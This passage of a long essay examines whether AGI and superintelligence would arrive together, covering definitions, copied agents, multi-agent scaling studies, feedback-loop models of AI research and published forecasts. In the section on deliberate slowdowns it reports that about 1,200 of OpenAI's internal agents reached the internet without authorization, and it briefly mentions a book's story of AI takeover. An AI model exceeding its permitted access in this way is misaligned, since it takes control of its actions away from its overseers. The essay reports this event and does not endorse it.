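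Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He admits that progress will eventually level off, but sees no good reason to expect that at the human level. He adds that mental abilities tend to be correlated in people, in rats and across animal species, and that the AI systems best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

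These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Newer models have more computing power and better training, so they would improve at most things even if the abilities had nothing else in common, just as a richer city tends to have both better hospitals and better orchestras. The correlations show that a single number can describe much of the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-6, but not that it can compare GPT-6 with a person, who is better at some things and worse at others.

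But ASI can be defined without treating intelligence as a single quantity. A system that does better than people at every task is ahead however the tasks are weighted. In this respect ASI is easier to define than AGI, because people can disagree about how much a single missing ability should count against AGI. The answer to "Smarter at what?" is "virtually everything," and a system could achieve that with a thousand separate mechanisms instead of one. Pinker's point does count against the assumption that a system far ahead in mathematics must soon be far ahead in everything else.

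Pinker is right about omniscience, but none of the definitions above requires it. Genewein and colleagues agree that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They list limits such as the speed of light, problems that take too long for any computer to solve, imprecise measurements, and experiments that must run in real time because nobody can simulate them accurately enough.

Greater intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed to answer a question, but it cannot always eliminate them. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 chemicals in a mixture is toxic, and a test can tell whether a sample contains it. A researcher who tests the chemicals one at a time might need 999 tests. A cleverer researcher would mix half of them together, test the mixture, and keep halving the group that must contain the toxic one. This takes at most 10 tests, because 2^10 is 1,024. Even a superintelligence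 with no other information could not guarantee an answer in fewer than 10, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

How far an ASI could outperform people therefore depends on how much room people have left to improve. If researchers in a field still need closer to 999 tests than 10, better thinking could save most of the work. But even an ASI might not be ten times faster than the experts of 2010 if researchers already choose their experiments well and each one takes five years, as with some drug trials.

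## The argument that AGI would already be superintelligent

Most of these definitions put AGI and ASI far apart, but some people argue that the first AGI would already be superintelligent, or would become so almost at once. They have three independent arguments. The first is that when machines acquire the last human ability, their other abilities will already be far above human level. The second is that whoever has one human-level program can run a million fast copies of it. The third is that the range from a dull person to a genius is so narrow that AI will cross it very quickly.

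### The last ability to arrive

In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagines a company that invites you to try its new AI. The AI can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorize your phone number. The company explains that it is a human-level AI, and that most people can't do those things either.

Nobody would deliberately build such a system, because every computer can already multiply. A real AGI would match people at its weakest tasks and beat them at others, often by a lot. Genewein and colleagues agree that "the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks."

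Yampolskiy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1998 compared the progress of computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic and rote memorization are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination are peaks. By the time computers match people at the peaks, they will be far better than people in the lowlands. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) illustrates how large such a gap can become. The best chess program overtook the highest human rating in 2006. By 2020 the best program had a rating of 3,558, while the human record was 2,882. If the two rating lists are comparable, that program should win about 98% of the points against the highest-rated human player in history.

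Whether AGI and ASI would arrive together depends on how they are defined. Suppose there are ten abilities, and machines reach human level in one more of them each year, from year 1 to year 10. Each ability then takes three more years to get far above human level. If AGI requires human level in all ten, it arrives in year 10, when seven abilities are already far above human level. If AGI requires human level in only six, it arrives in year 6, when three abilities are far above it. If ASI requires nine abilities far above human level, it arrives in year 12, two years after AGI by the strict definition and six years after by the looser one.

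If the tenth ability instead takes until year 15, ASI still arrives in year 12, three years before AGI by the strict definition. This is absurd, because an ASI should also be an AGI. The order is reversed because this definition of ASI allows one exception and the definition of AGI allows none. If both allow the same exceptions, AGI comes three years before ASI, because the last ability that counts still has to get from human level to far above it. The two could arrive together only if that ability skipped the human range.

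The argument works best if AGI requires a full score on all ten abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, and ASI only has to beat every individual at most tasks, as Morris and colleagues define it. A system that lacked only long-term memory might meet both definitions soon after acquiring it. But if AGI means typical ability at most tasks, the first AGI could still be worse than people at many of the remaining tasks. The argument also fails if ASI has to be better than 20,000 experts, as in Genewein and colleagues' version, since a system can be far better than any individual without meeting that standard.

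A system with nine superhuman abilities and one average ability might not be superhuman at its work if every task needs the average one. A surgeon who knows everything about anatomy but has average hands is probably an average surgeon. If the last ability AI acquires limits it in the same way, the first AGI will be close to human level in practice.

### Copies that share what they learn

Copying would matter even for an AGI that was exactly as good as a typical person at everything. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power:

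- It can take in and produce information much faster. Today's models can read several books in seconds.
- It can think faster, or follow more lines of thought at the same time.
- It can have a far larger working memory and memorize large parts of the internet.
- It can move to a different computer, perhaps even while running.
- Its owner can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and can pause, back up and restart the copies.
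- Copies can share their experiences. If they are identical, they can even share the weight updates that result from those experiences.

Copies would also get cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They add that more advanced systems may need much more computing power per copy, which would offset some of the savings.

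Shared learning is the most distinctive item on the list. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever described superintelligence as an extremely good learner, like a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old, that would learn its jobs after release. Patel said that if copies of one model learned every job in the economy and then merged what they had learned, the result would in effect be superintelligent, even if nobody had improved the learning method. Sutskever replied that very rapid economic growth was possible but that its speed was hard to predict, because the world is large and different parts of it move at different speeds.

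Merging would produce breadth more easily than depth. If 1,000 copies each spent a year in a different job, the merged model would have a year of experience in 1,000 professions, which no person has ever had, but a specialist with twenty years in any one of them may still be better at it. Twenty copies doing the same job could gain depth by pooling what they learn, but not if each result takes years, as in some drug trials.

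Copies can also draw the wrong conclusions from shared records. Genewein and colleagues note that observing someone else's experience may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. For example, if a doctor gives a strong drug only to the sickest patients, the records may show that patients who received it died more often. A copy that doesn't know why the doctor chose the drug could mistakenly conclude that it is dangerous.

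### What a million copies could speed up

Extra workers help only with work that they can divide. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel processors in 1967. If N workers can split a share p of a project, and the rest has to happen in sequence, the project goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

With p at 95%, twenty copies make the project about 10 times as fast, and a hundred make it about 17 times as fast. A million copies make it just under 20 times as fast, and no number of copies can reach 20 times, because the other 5% of the work takes the same amount of time however many copies there are.

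The same limit applies to teams of people, which matters for the comparison with 20,000 experts. Suppose a project would take one worker 100 months, with 95 months of work that can be divided up, three months of thinking that has to happen in order, and two months of waiting for cells to grow. A million copies would finish in five months, and 20,000 equally skilled people would finish only about three hours later.

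Faster thinking helps more. If the copies think ten times as fast as people, the three months of thinking shrink to nine days, and the project takes 2.3 months. But however fast they think, the project takes at least two months, because the cells don't grow any faster. So the copies can finish at most 2.5 times as fast as the human team, far short of the factor of ten that Genewein and colleagues have in mind for an ASI. To do better, they would need to avoid the experiment or choose a shorter one, which takes skill rather than faster thinking or more copies.

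However, Amdahl's law assumes a project of fixed size. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. A million copies could run fifty projects at once, each with 20,000 workers, which hardly any company could do.

Work on some problems also consists almost entirely of separate attempts. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents finds it is 63%, and with 50,000 agents it is more than 99%. This helps explain why OpenAI could make good use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, where a computer could check the result. But the calculation requires the attempts to be independent, and copies of the same program tend to make the same mistakes.

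### Experiments with teams of agents

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much this matters. The name comes from Max Ringelmann, who reported in 1913 that people each contribute less as their group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna had teams of 1 to 30 small language models answer questions, read each other's answers and revise their own. They then calculated how many independent agents each team was worth:

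effective agents = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how strongly the agents' answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. If ρ stays at 0.1 as the team grows, a million agents are worth no more than 10 independent ones. In the debates, ρ was roughly 0.57 to 0.85 depending on the test, so 30 agents were worth about 1.2 to 1.8. On math problems, agents that reconsidered their answers without seeing anyone else's were worth about 6.

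These figures measure the variety of answers, not their quality. Thirty mathematicians who all give the right answer to an easy question also count as one effective agent. Debate improved individual answers, but they improved about as much when each agent only reviewed its own. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, only mixing different models raised the limit.

Yang, Qu and colleagues found the same pattern in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), where two agents that differed in things like their model or instructions could match or beat 16 identical ones. This is a problem for the argument from copying, because exact copies are the least diverse team possible. Human experts start with different training and experience. Copies could gain some of that diversity by working in different jobs before they work together, but merging everything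 they learned would make them alike again.

Larger teams also have to spend more effort on coordination. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li (2026) added identical agents to a team and found that the best number depended on the task and that coordination overhead eventually lowered performance. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tested teams that kept a memory of earlier tasks. Larger teams usually did better, but with one model three agents beat five, and with another five beat seven from about the fifth task on.

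The largest team in this research had more than 1,000 agents. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes its performance as growing logarithmically with the number of agents. If that continued, going from 1,000 agents to a million would help only as much as going from one agent to 1,000. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe the growth as logistic, which would limit large teams even more, because a logistic curve eventually flattens.

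The type of work matters more than any of this. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of teams in 260 configurations. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator raised the average score from 35% to 63%, because their agents could look into different sources at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, but only the third was necessary.

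Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget. This is a fair way to test how best to use a fixed budget, but it leaves out the main benefit of copying an AGI, which is the added computing power. The agents in all these experiments were also much weaker than an AGI would be, and a system as capable as a typical person should at least recognize when a task doesn't need to be divided. The experiments therefore leave open whether a million AGIs would be better than one, but they do show that a large number of copies is not enough for superintelligence, and that how much the copies add depends on whether they can divide the work, check it and avoid sharing the same blind spots.

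### How wide is the human range?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model*, on Read the Sequences, puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end of a long scale of intelligence. People tend to picture a much shorter scale, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky places those two next to each other because they have nearly the same brain design, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was the genius.

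If that is right, an AI that reaches the village idiot's level should soon pass Einstein's. Bostrom makes the same point in *Superintelligence*, where he compares AI to a train that might not pause at "Humanville Station" and will probably rush straight through. When Yudkowsky showed this scale at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

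Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts tested the idea against history in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), which pointed out that chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better players before one beat Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts later collected more cases, with figures for Go in Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), for the strategy game StarCraft in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), and for image classification in a 2020 summary.

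| Task | Range crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional level | About 21 years |
| Classifying images | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

The early dates are uncertain. The chess figure starts with a 1957 program whose rating comes from a chart that AI Impacts could not trace to a source, and Go programs rarely played in rated tournaments before they went online. But no plausible correction would reduce either figure from decades to months.

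A better objection is that these ranges mostly reflect differences in training. A chess beginner and a world champion differ in thousands of hours of practice as well as in talent. Yudkowsky's claim is about the design of brains, so a fairer test would compare people who had all practiced for years, and the range would be narrower. AI can cross the top of that range quickly. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs took six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating one of the world's best players.

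Recent systems have also crossed the human range much faster than chess programs did. OpenAI's systems went from failing most problems in a high school math competition to producing the Navier–Stokes proof in a little over two years, and the best ARC-AGI-3 scores went from near zero to above a typical person's within months. But other abilities, such as learning a job over several months, have improved much more slowly.

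Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein. He added that AI had spent less than 7% of its 75-year history, or about five years, crossing it. That is fast compared with 49 years, but it is long enough to treat human-level AI as a distinct stage for most practical purposes.

There is also no neutral way to measure the distance. In chess ratings, the human range runs from about 800 to 2,882, and the programs of 2020 had reached only 676 points above it. Humans span most of the line on that scale, so Hofstadter looks right, but Yudkowsky looks right if you measure differences in brain design. The same facts fit the claim that Einstein was only slightly more intelligent than his colleagues, but that slight differences matter enormously in physics, and the claim that he was enormously more intelligent.

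Yudkowsky's scale puts the best human close to the typical one, and superintelligence far above both. Even if the scale is correct, it doesn't show that AGI and ASI are the same. The narrower the human range is, the larger the gap between AGI and ASI looks by comparison. The two could still arrive together if AI progresses fast enough, which may depend on whether AI speeds up its own development.

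### Who thinks AGI and ASI are the same?

Fewer people accept the full conclusion than the popularity of the arguments suggests. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, distinguish superhuman AI from superintelligence in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define superhuman AI as AI that does better than the most competent people across all sorts of difficult tasks, and superintelligence as AI so capable that even groups of people can't compete with it in any domain of practical importance. The book mostly uses the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters in its story of an AI takeover, where the AIs start out only slightly smarter than people.

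Yampolskiy comes closest to accepting this argument. His 2021 paper states the relationship as "HLAI ≤ AGI = SAI," where HLAI is human-level AI and SAI is superintelligence. But he uses "AGI" to mean a system that can learn anything that any agent can learn efficiently, including things no person can, such as working out a password from the sound of typing. He argues that people therefore aren't general intelligences, and that a system limited to what people can do would be only an HLAI.

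His equating of AGI with superintelligence doesn't support the claim that human-level AI would already be superintelligent, because what most people call AGI is his HLAI, which he distinguishes from superintelligence. He also concludes that the debate about how fast AI will go from human level to superintelligence "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions," meaning an extremely rapid transition. But his definition only makes the time between AGI and superintelligence zero, and doesn't change how long AI would take to get from human level to superintelligence.

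Yampolskiy has used the terms differently elsewhere. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he said in 2024 that AGI used to mean something like an average artificial person and that people had begun to talk about it "as if it's superintelligence." He thought AGI already existed by the older definition, because AI did better than an average person when you averaged over common human tasks. He also treats AGI and superintelligence as two different things in Info-Tech's *Our Guest Roman Yampolskiy Discusses*, where he says that we seem to be creating AGI "and then quickly after superintelligence."

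## How long the step from AGI to ASI would take

Yampolskiy's "quickly" could mean a month or thirty years. If ASI arrives a few months after AGI, nobody will have time to pass laws for AGI first. If the step takes decades, a child born in the year AGI arrives could start work before ASI does. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities emerged in the late 2020s. They think the most relevant early sign of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research, and most arguments for a short interval depend on that speed-up.

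### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

I. J. Good concluded in 1965 that because an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The argument starts with a machine that already beats every person, so it doesn't cover the step from AGI to that machine. It also doesn't establish how much better each new machine would be, or how long it would take to build.

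The philosopher David Chalmers filled in some of this in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a system at human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. His argument is:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
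4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each premise comes with the condition that nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI with an *extendible* method, meaning one they can improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is plausibly extendible, while having children is not, because having more of them doesn't make them smarter.

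The third premise depends on the further assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as intelligent as the original. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Even with steady gains of 10%, fifty generations at six months each would take 25 years. The argument therefore gives more support to the claim that AI++ will come than to the claim that it will come soon.

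### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and that such a strong claim needs strong evidence. He gives several reasons to doubt it. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. One slow step can hold up a whole process, however fast the other steps become. Chips and energy face physical limits. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. He also thinks Chalmers gives too little support for the assumption about proportionate increases.

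The chess evidence can be read two ways, because steady growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. A 400-point lead means expected odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 400 points every few years multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent tenfold each time. Nobody knows whether growth in the ability to design AI is more like the growth in ratings or the growth in odds.

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy published a calculation of what would happen if designing machines had the diminishing returns seen in chess. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, ten times as much time produces only about 13 times as much intelligence. Self-improvement can then continue forever without an intelligence explosion, which refutes Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" follow. But the calculation doesn't show that AI research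 follows this law.

Thorstad's other objections are good reasons to expect growth to slow eventually, but the time between AGI and ASI depends on whether growth slows before AI reaches ASI.

### A model of the feedback loop

A simple model makes the disagreement more precise. Let R be all the research done so far and A the capability of AI software. Suppose that each doubling of R yields r doublings of A. In suitable units,

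A = R^r

so doubling A requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Now suppose AI does all the research, so that the amount of research per month is proportional to A. Compared with the previous doubling, each new doubling of A requires 2^(1/r) times as much additional research, but the AI works twice as fast. Therefore

next doubling time / last doubling time = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much research as the one before. Research also runs twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes only 0.79 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. If r is 1, the doubling time stays the same, which is ordinary exponential growth.

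Nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from ASI. Suppose there are ten, a 1,024-fold increase, and the first takes three months:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | about 4,500 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 13 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 19 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 13 months |
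| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 8 months |

If r is above 1, the model implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is less than 15 months at r = 1.5. Genewein and colleagues note that in real, finite systems, such growth slows long before that point, producing an S-shaped curve. If r is below 1, there is no explosion, but the step from AGI to ASI can still be fairly short if it takes only a few doublings. The 4,500-year figure is also unrealistic, because the model leaves out further hardware growth.

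### Estimates of r and what they leave out

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates r by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. It concludes that software has probably improved faster, which would put r above 1. A follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), uses a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of about 1.2. In the table, that range corresponds to times from eight months to 4,500 years, so the estimate hardly narrows down how long the step would take.

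Eth and Davidson measure research effort by the number of human researchers, but researchers also need computing power for experiments. Suppose software efficiency triples each year, which is 1.58 doublings, while the number of researchers doubles. If progress depends only on the number of researchers, r is 1.58, and with AI doing the research, each doubling of efficiency would take 0.77 times as long as the one before.

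Now suppose that computing power for experiments has also grown fourfold a year, and that it contributes as much to research as people do. Research input has then doubled 1.5 times a year, so r is only about 1.06. And if AI takes over the research while the supply of chips stays fixed, doubling the AI's capability doubles just one of the two inputs. Research speeds up by a factor of √2 instead of 2, and each doubling takes

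2^(1/1.06) / √2 ≈ 1.36

times as long as the last. The record of software progress is the same in both cases, but one predicts an explosion and the other a slowdown.

Eth and Davidson treat fixed computing power and training time as the two main obstacles. If each generation is twice as capable as the last and takes three months to train, ten doublings take at least two and a half years, whatever r is. They reply that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI could progressively shorten them. That is plausible for small experiments but less clear for questions that researchers can answer only by training a model at full scale.

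Other omitted factors could make the loop stronger. For example, AI can also help design better chips. Genewein and colleagues add that teams of AIs could free up resources by specializing, then use those resources to add more agents and specialize further. But they say today's agent teams gain mostly from working in parallel, not from specialization.

### How much AI already contributes to AI research

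In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jakub Pachocki, warned that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they cited data from Anthropic, where AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

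But companies can automate many tasks without speeding up progress much. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, points out that many companies where AI writes nearly all the code release software only moderately faster than before, and that it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects people to keep doing the work that is hard to specify as a task, and that work would remain a bottleneck. On Anthropic's chart, the share of work at the highest level of automation was still 0%.

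Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR tried to measure the speed of progress at Anthropic, which it estimated had roughly doubled. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

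Other reasonable methods give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. To explain the lower figure of 1.4, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR is confident, however, that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

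Lightly supervised work can't easily account for all of the speed-up. Even if AI had done 26% of the work instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. The rest would have to come from AI's help with closely supervised work, from experiments nobody would otherwise have run, or from causes other than AI.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration," which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

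An extrapolation can reach such a date by assuming that the pace of progress keeps doubling. At double the old pace, two years' worth of progress takes one year. If the pace doubles again after each such block, the next block takes six months, the one after that takes three, and all the blocks after the first fit into a single year. But if the pace rises after each block from two times the old rate to three, then four, then five, the next blocks take eight months, six months and nearly five. Progress is still very fast, but the blocks no longer all fit into a finite period. A single measured doubling of the pace is consistent with both patterns.

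METR's finding also fits any value of r. As AI takes over more of the work, the amount of research rises and progress accelerates, even if r is well below 1. The model's prediction about whether doubling times shrink or grow applies only once AI does nearly all the work. The finding is therefore strong evidence that automated research would be fast, but much weaker evidence that it would keep getting faster.

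### Naam, Smith and their critics

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. A loop that just sustains itself corresponds to r = 1 in the model above. If Naam's measure of strength is comparable to r, the estimate implies an r between 0.1 and 0.2, below the lower limit that Davidson and Houlden use.

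Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes Naam's main reasons. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short parts of the research process. Each gain in AI capability speeds up research less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

That last point has not held up well. Naam published in September, before METR's assessment. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a single jump, but that Anthropic's internal models make this view untenable. The acceleration also surprised people who expect AI to have large effects, such as Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

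Diminishing returns are harder to dismiss. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, rising spending explains some of the acceleration, and spending can't keep rising at the same rate forever. But the data come from a period when AI did only part of the research, so they may not show how strong the loop will be once AI does all of it.

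Dwarkesh Patel gives the most direct argument against Naam. In an essay Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, because researchers can check results and much of the progress comes from persistence and combining ideas from neighboring fields. AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving the Navier–Stokes problem in about three years, and he expects similar progress in AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) predicts superintelligence by 2030, though he grants that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful.

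The comparison with mathematics works well for tasks like making a program run faster, but it is weaker for ideas that only a large training run can test. A failed training run may tie up a great many chips for months, whereas a failed proof wastes almost nothing. It is therefore important to choose well which ideas to test, and current models are weak at this.

Smith is agnostic about whether there will be an intelligence explosion and increasingly doubts that it is the right thing to argue about. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he predicted that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" with or without one. That is a reasonable point about 2040, but it doesn't help someone deciding what to do in 2028, when the world could look very different depending on whether an explosion happens. According to an earlier post on Smith's blog, Noahpinion, daily life had changed little even though an intelligence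 explosion was supposedly under way, so we may not be able to infer from the time between AGI and ASI how soon most people would notice.

### The frictions DeepMind lists

Genewein and colleagues do not forecast how long the step from AGI to ASI will take. Instead, they list seven frictions and what might counteract each of them:

| Friction | What could counteract it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations and data that AI generates by acting |
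| Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency, new infrastructure |
| Large pretrained networks are not enough | Research into new methods, with help from AI |
| Research gets harder | More AI researchers and better choices of experiments |
| AI can't form new concepts from raw data | Larger AI teams, or training through interaction |
| Nobody can evaluate general ability beyond human level | AI that helps create and run evaluations |
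| People deliberately slow down | Competition between companies and countries |

Genewein and colleagues give the most detailed reply to the claim that research gets harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months, or within hours by diverting computing power from other work. This would address a shortage of researchers but not slow experiments, and Genewein and colleagues accept that chip factories and physical experiments can't speed up without limit.

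Evaluation may be a more serious problem, because a self-improving system needs some way to tell whether a change made it better. A chess system can play against its previous version, but there is no such test for general intelligence, least of all above human level. If the system uses a score that reflects only some abilities, it will improve those. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes how readily people infer that general superintelligence will follow soon after AI automates AI research, while the industry has increasingly concentrated on coding and AI research. A feedback loop in those fields could produce a superhuman AI researcher that was still mediocre at law or teaching. It would be an ASI only if its research fixed those weaknesses.

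Deliberate slowdowns are already happening. Stan reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after about 1,200 of its internal agents reached the internet without authorization. Such a pause can lengthen the interval even if r is well above 1, but only while competitors also hold back or remain behind.

### Stated forecasts

Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human level by 2029 and that the singularity would follow 16 years later, in 2045. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel told Shapira that he agreed about 2029 but thought Kurzweil had "underestimated the exponent" after that. Goertzel expects progress to speed up once AGI exists because it could rewrite its own code and build itself better hardware. The chapter title for that part of the interview gives the interval as "a Matter of Months."

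The AI Futures Project, which includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, also thinks the step could take months. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and superintelligent by the end of that year. In its December 2025 model, the group emphasizes research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments. If AI systems improve their own taste fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress keeps accelerating even without more chips. If not, the step can take years.

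Davidson and Houlden consider what happens once AI can do all AI research. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at the earlier rate would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. Even three years of progress in one might not be enough to get from AGI to ASI.

At the slower end, Naam expects AI to advance much faster than nearly any other technology, but not to explode into superintelligence anytime soon. Narayanan expects no sudden break even if AI can do every well-defined task in most office jobs. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast it will get there. Naam and Cotra, for example, can agree that AI is improving AI and still disagree by years or decades about how long the step from AGI to ASI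 would take.

The forecasts also use different start and end points. A superhuman programmer may arrive before AGI, because it doesn't need AGI's other abilities, while an AI that can do all AI research may already be well above a typical person. An ASI that only has to beat every individual could arrive long before one that has to beat a group of 20,000 experts. Two people with the same view of the technology could therefore give intervals of six months and six years.

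### Byrnes on a sudden jump

Steven Byrnes expects one of the fastest transitions of all, although he thinks language models will never become AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that AGI will come from a different paradigm, closer to the way the brain learns, and that there will be very little warning. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Human-level intelligence depends on a fairly simple core learning algorithm, which language models lack.
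2. Without human text to imitate, a system with an incomplete version of this algorithm would do little that seemed impressive.
3. Once it works well enough to seem impressive, it needs very little further research to become superintelligent.

Language models sound capable early on because they copy what people have written, so everyone can watch them improve. A system that had to work things out for itself might seem unimpressive until shortly before it surpassed people. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to ASI would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, which a team of 30 could finish in a year or less if they could divide it evenly. Byrnes says that *AI 2027* implies millions of person-years.

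Byrnes holds both that a piece is missing and that AGI and ASI barely differ in practice. The missing piece would be hard to find, but once researchers had it, a system built with it would pass through the human range too quickly for AGI to be a separate stage. If Byrnes is right, estimates of r and METR's measurements would not help anyone predict the transition, because they track progress in language models.

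The third premise has the least support. Even if the core algorithm is short, finding the right settings, training environment and goals could take years. Deep learning needed a lot of such work after its basic ideas were published. Byrnes can reply that computers were too slow for most of that time, whereas a new method could use existing data centers. But the system would still need to gain experience, some of which may have to come from the physical world in real time. If a brain-like learner became impressive and then improved only gradually for several years, despite having plenty of computing power, that would show Byrnes was wrong about the jump, even if he was right about the missing piece.

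## What the distinction is used for, and the terms proposed instead

Forecasters can work with loose definitions of AGI and ASI, but the terms also appear in contracts, proposed laws and arguments about safety, where their exact meaning matters more.

### A contract that depended on AGI

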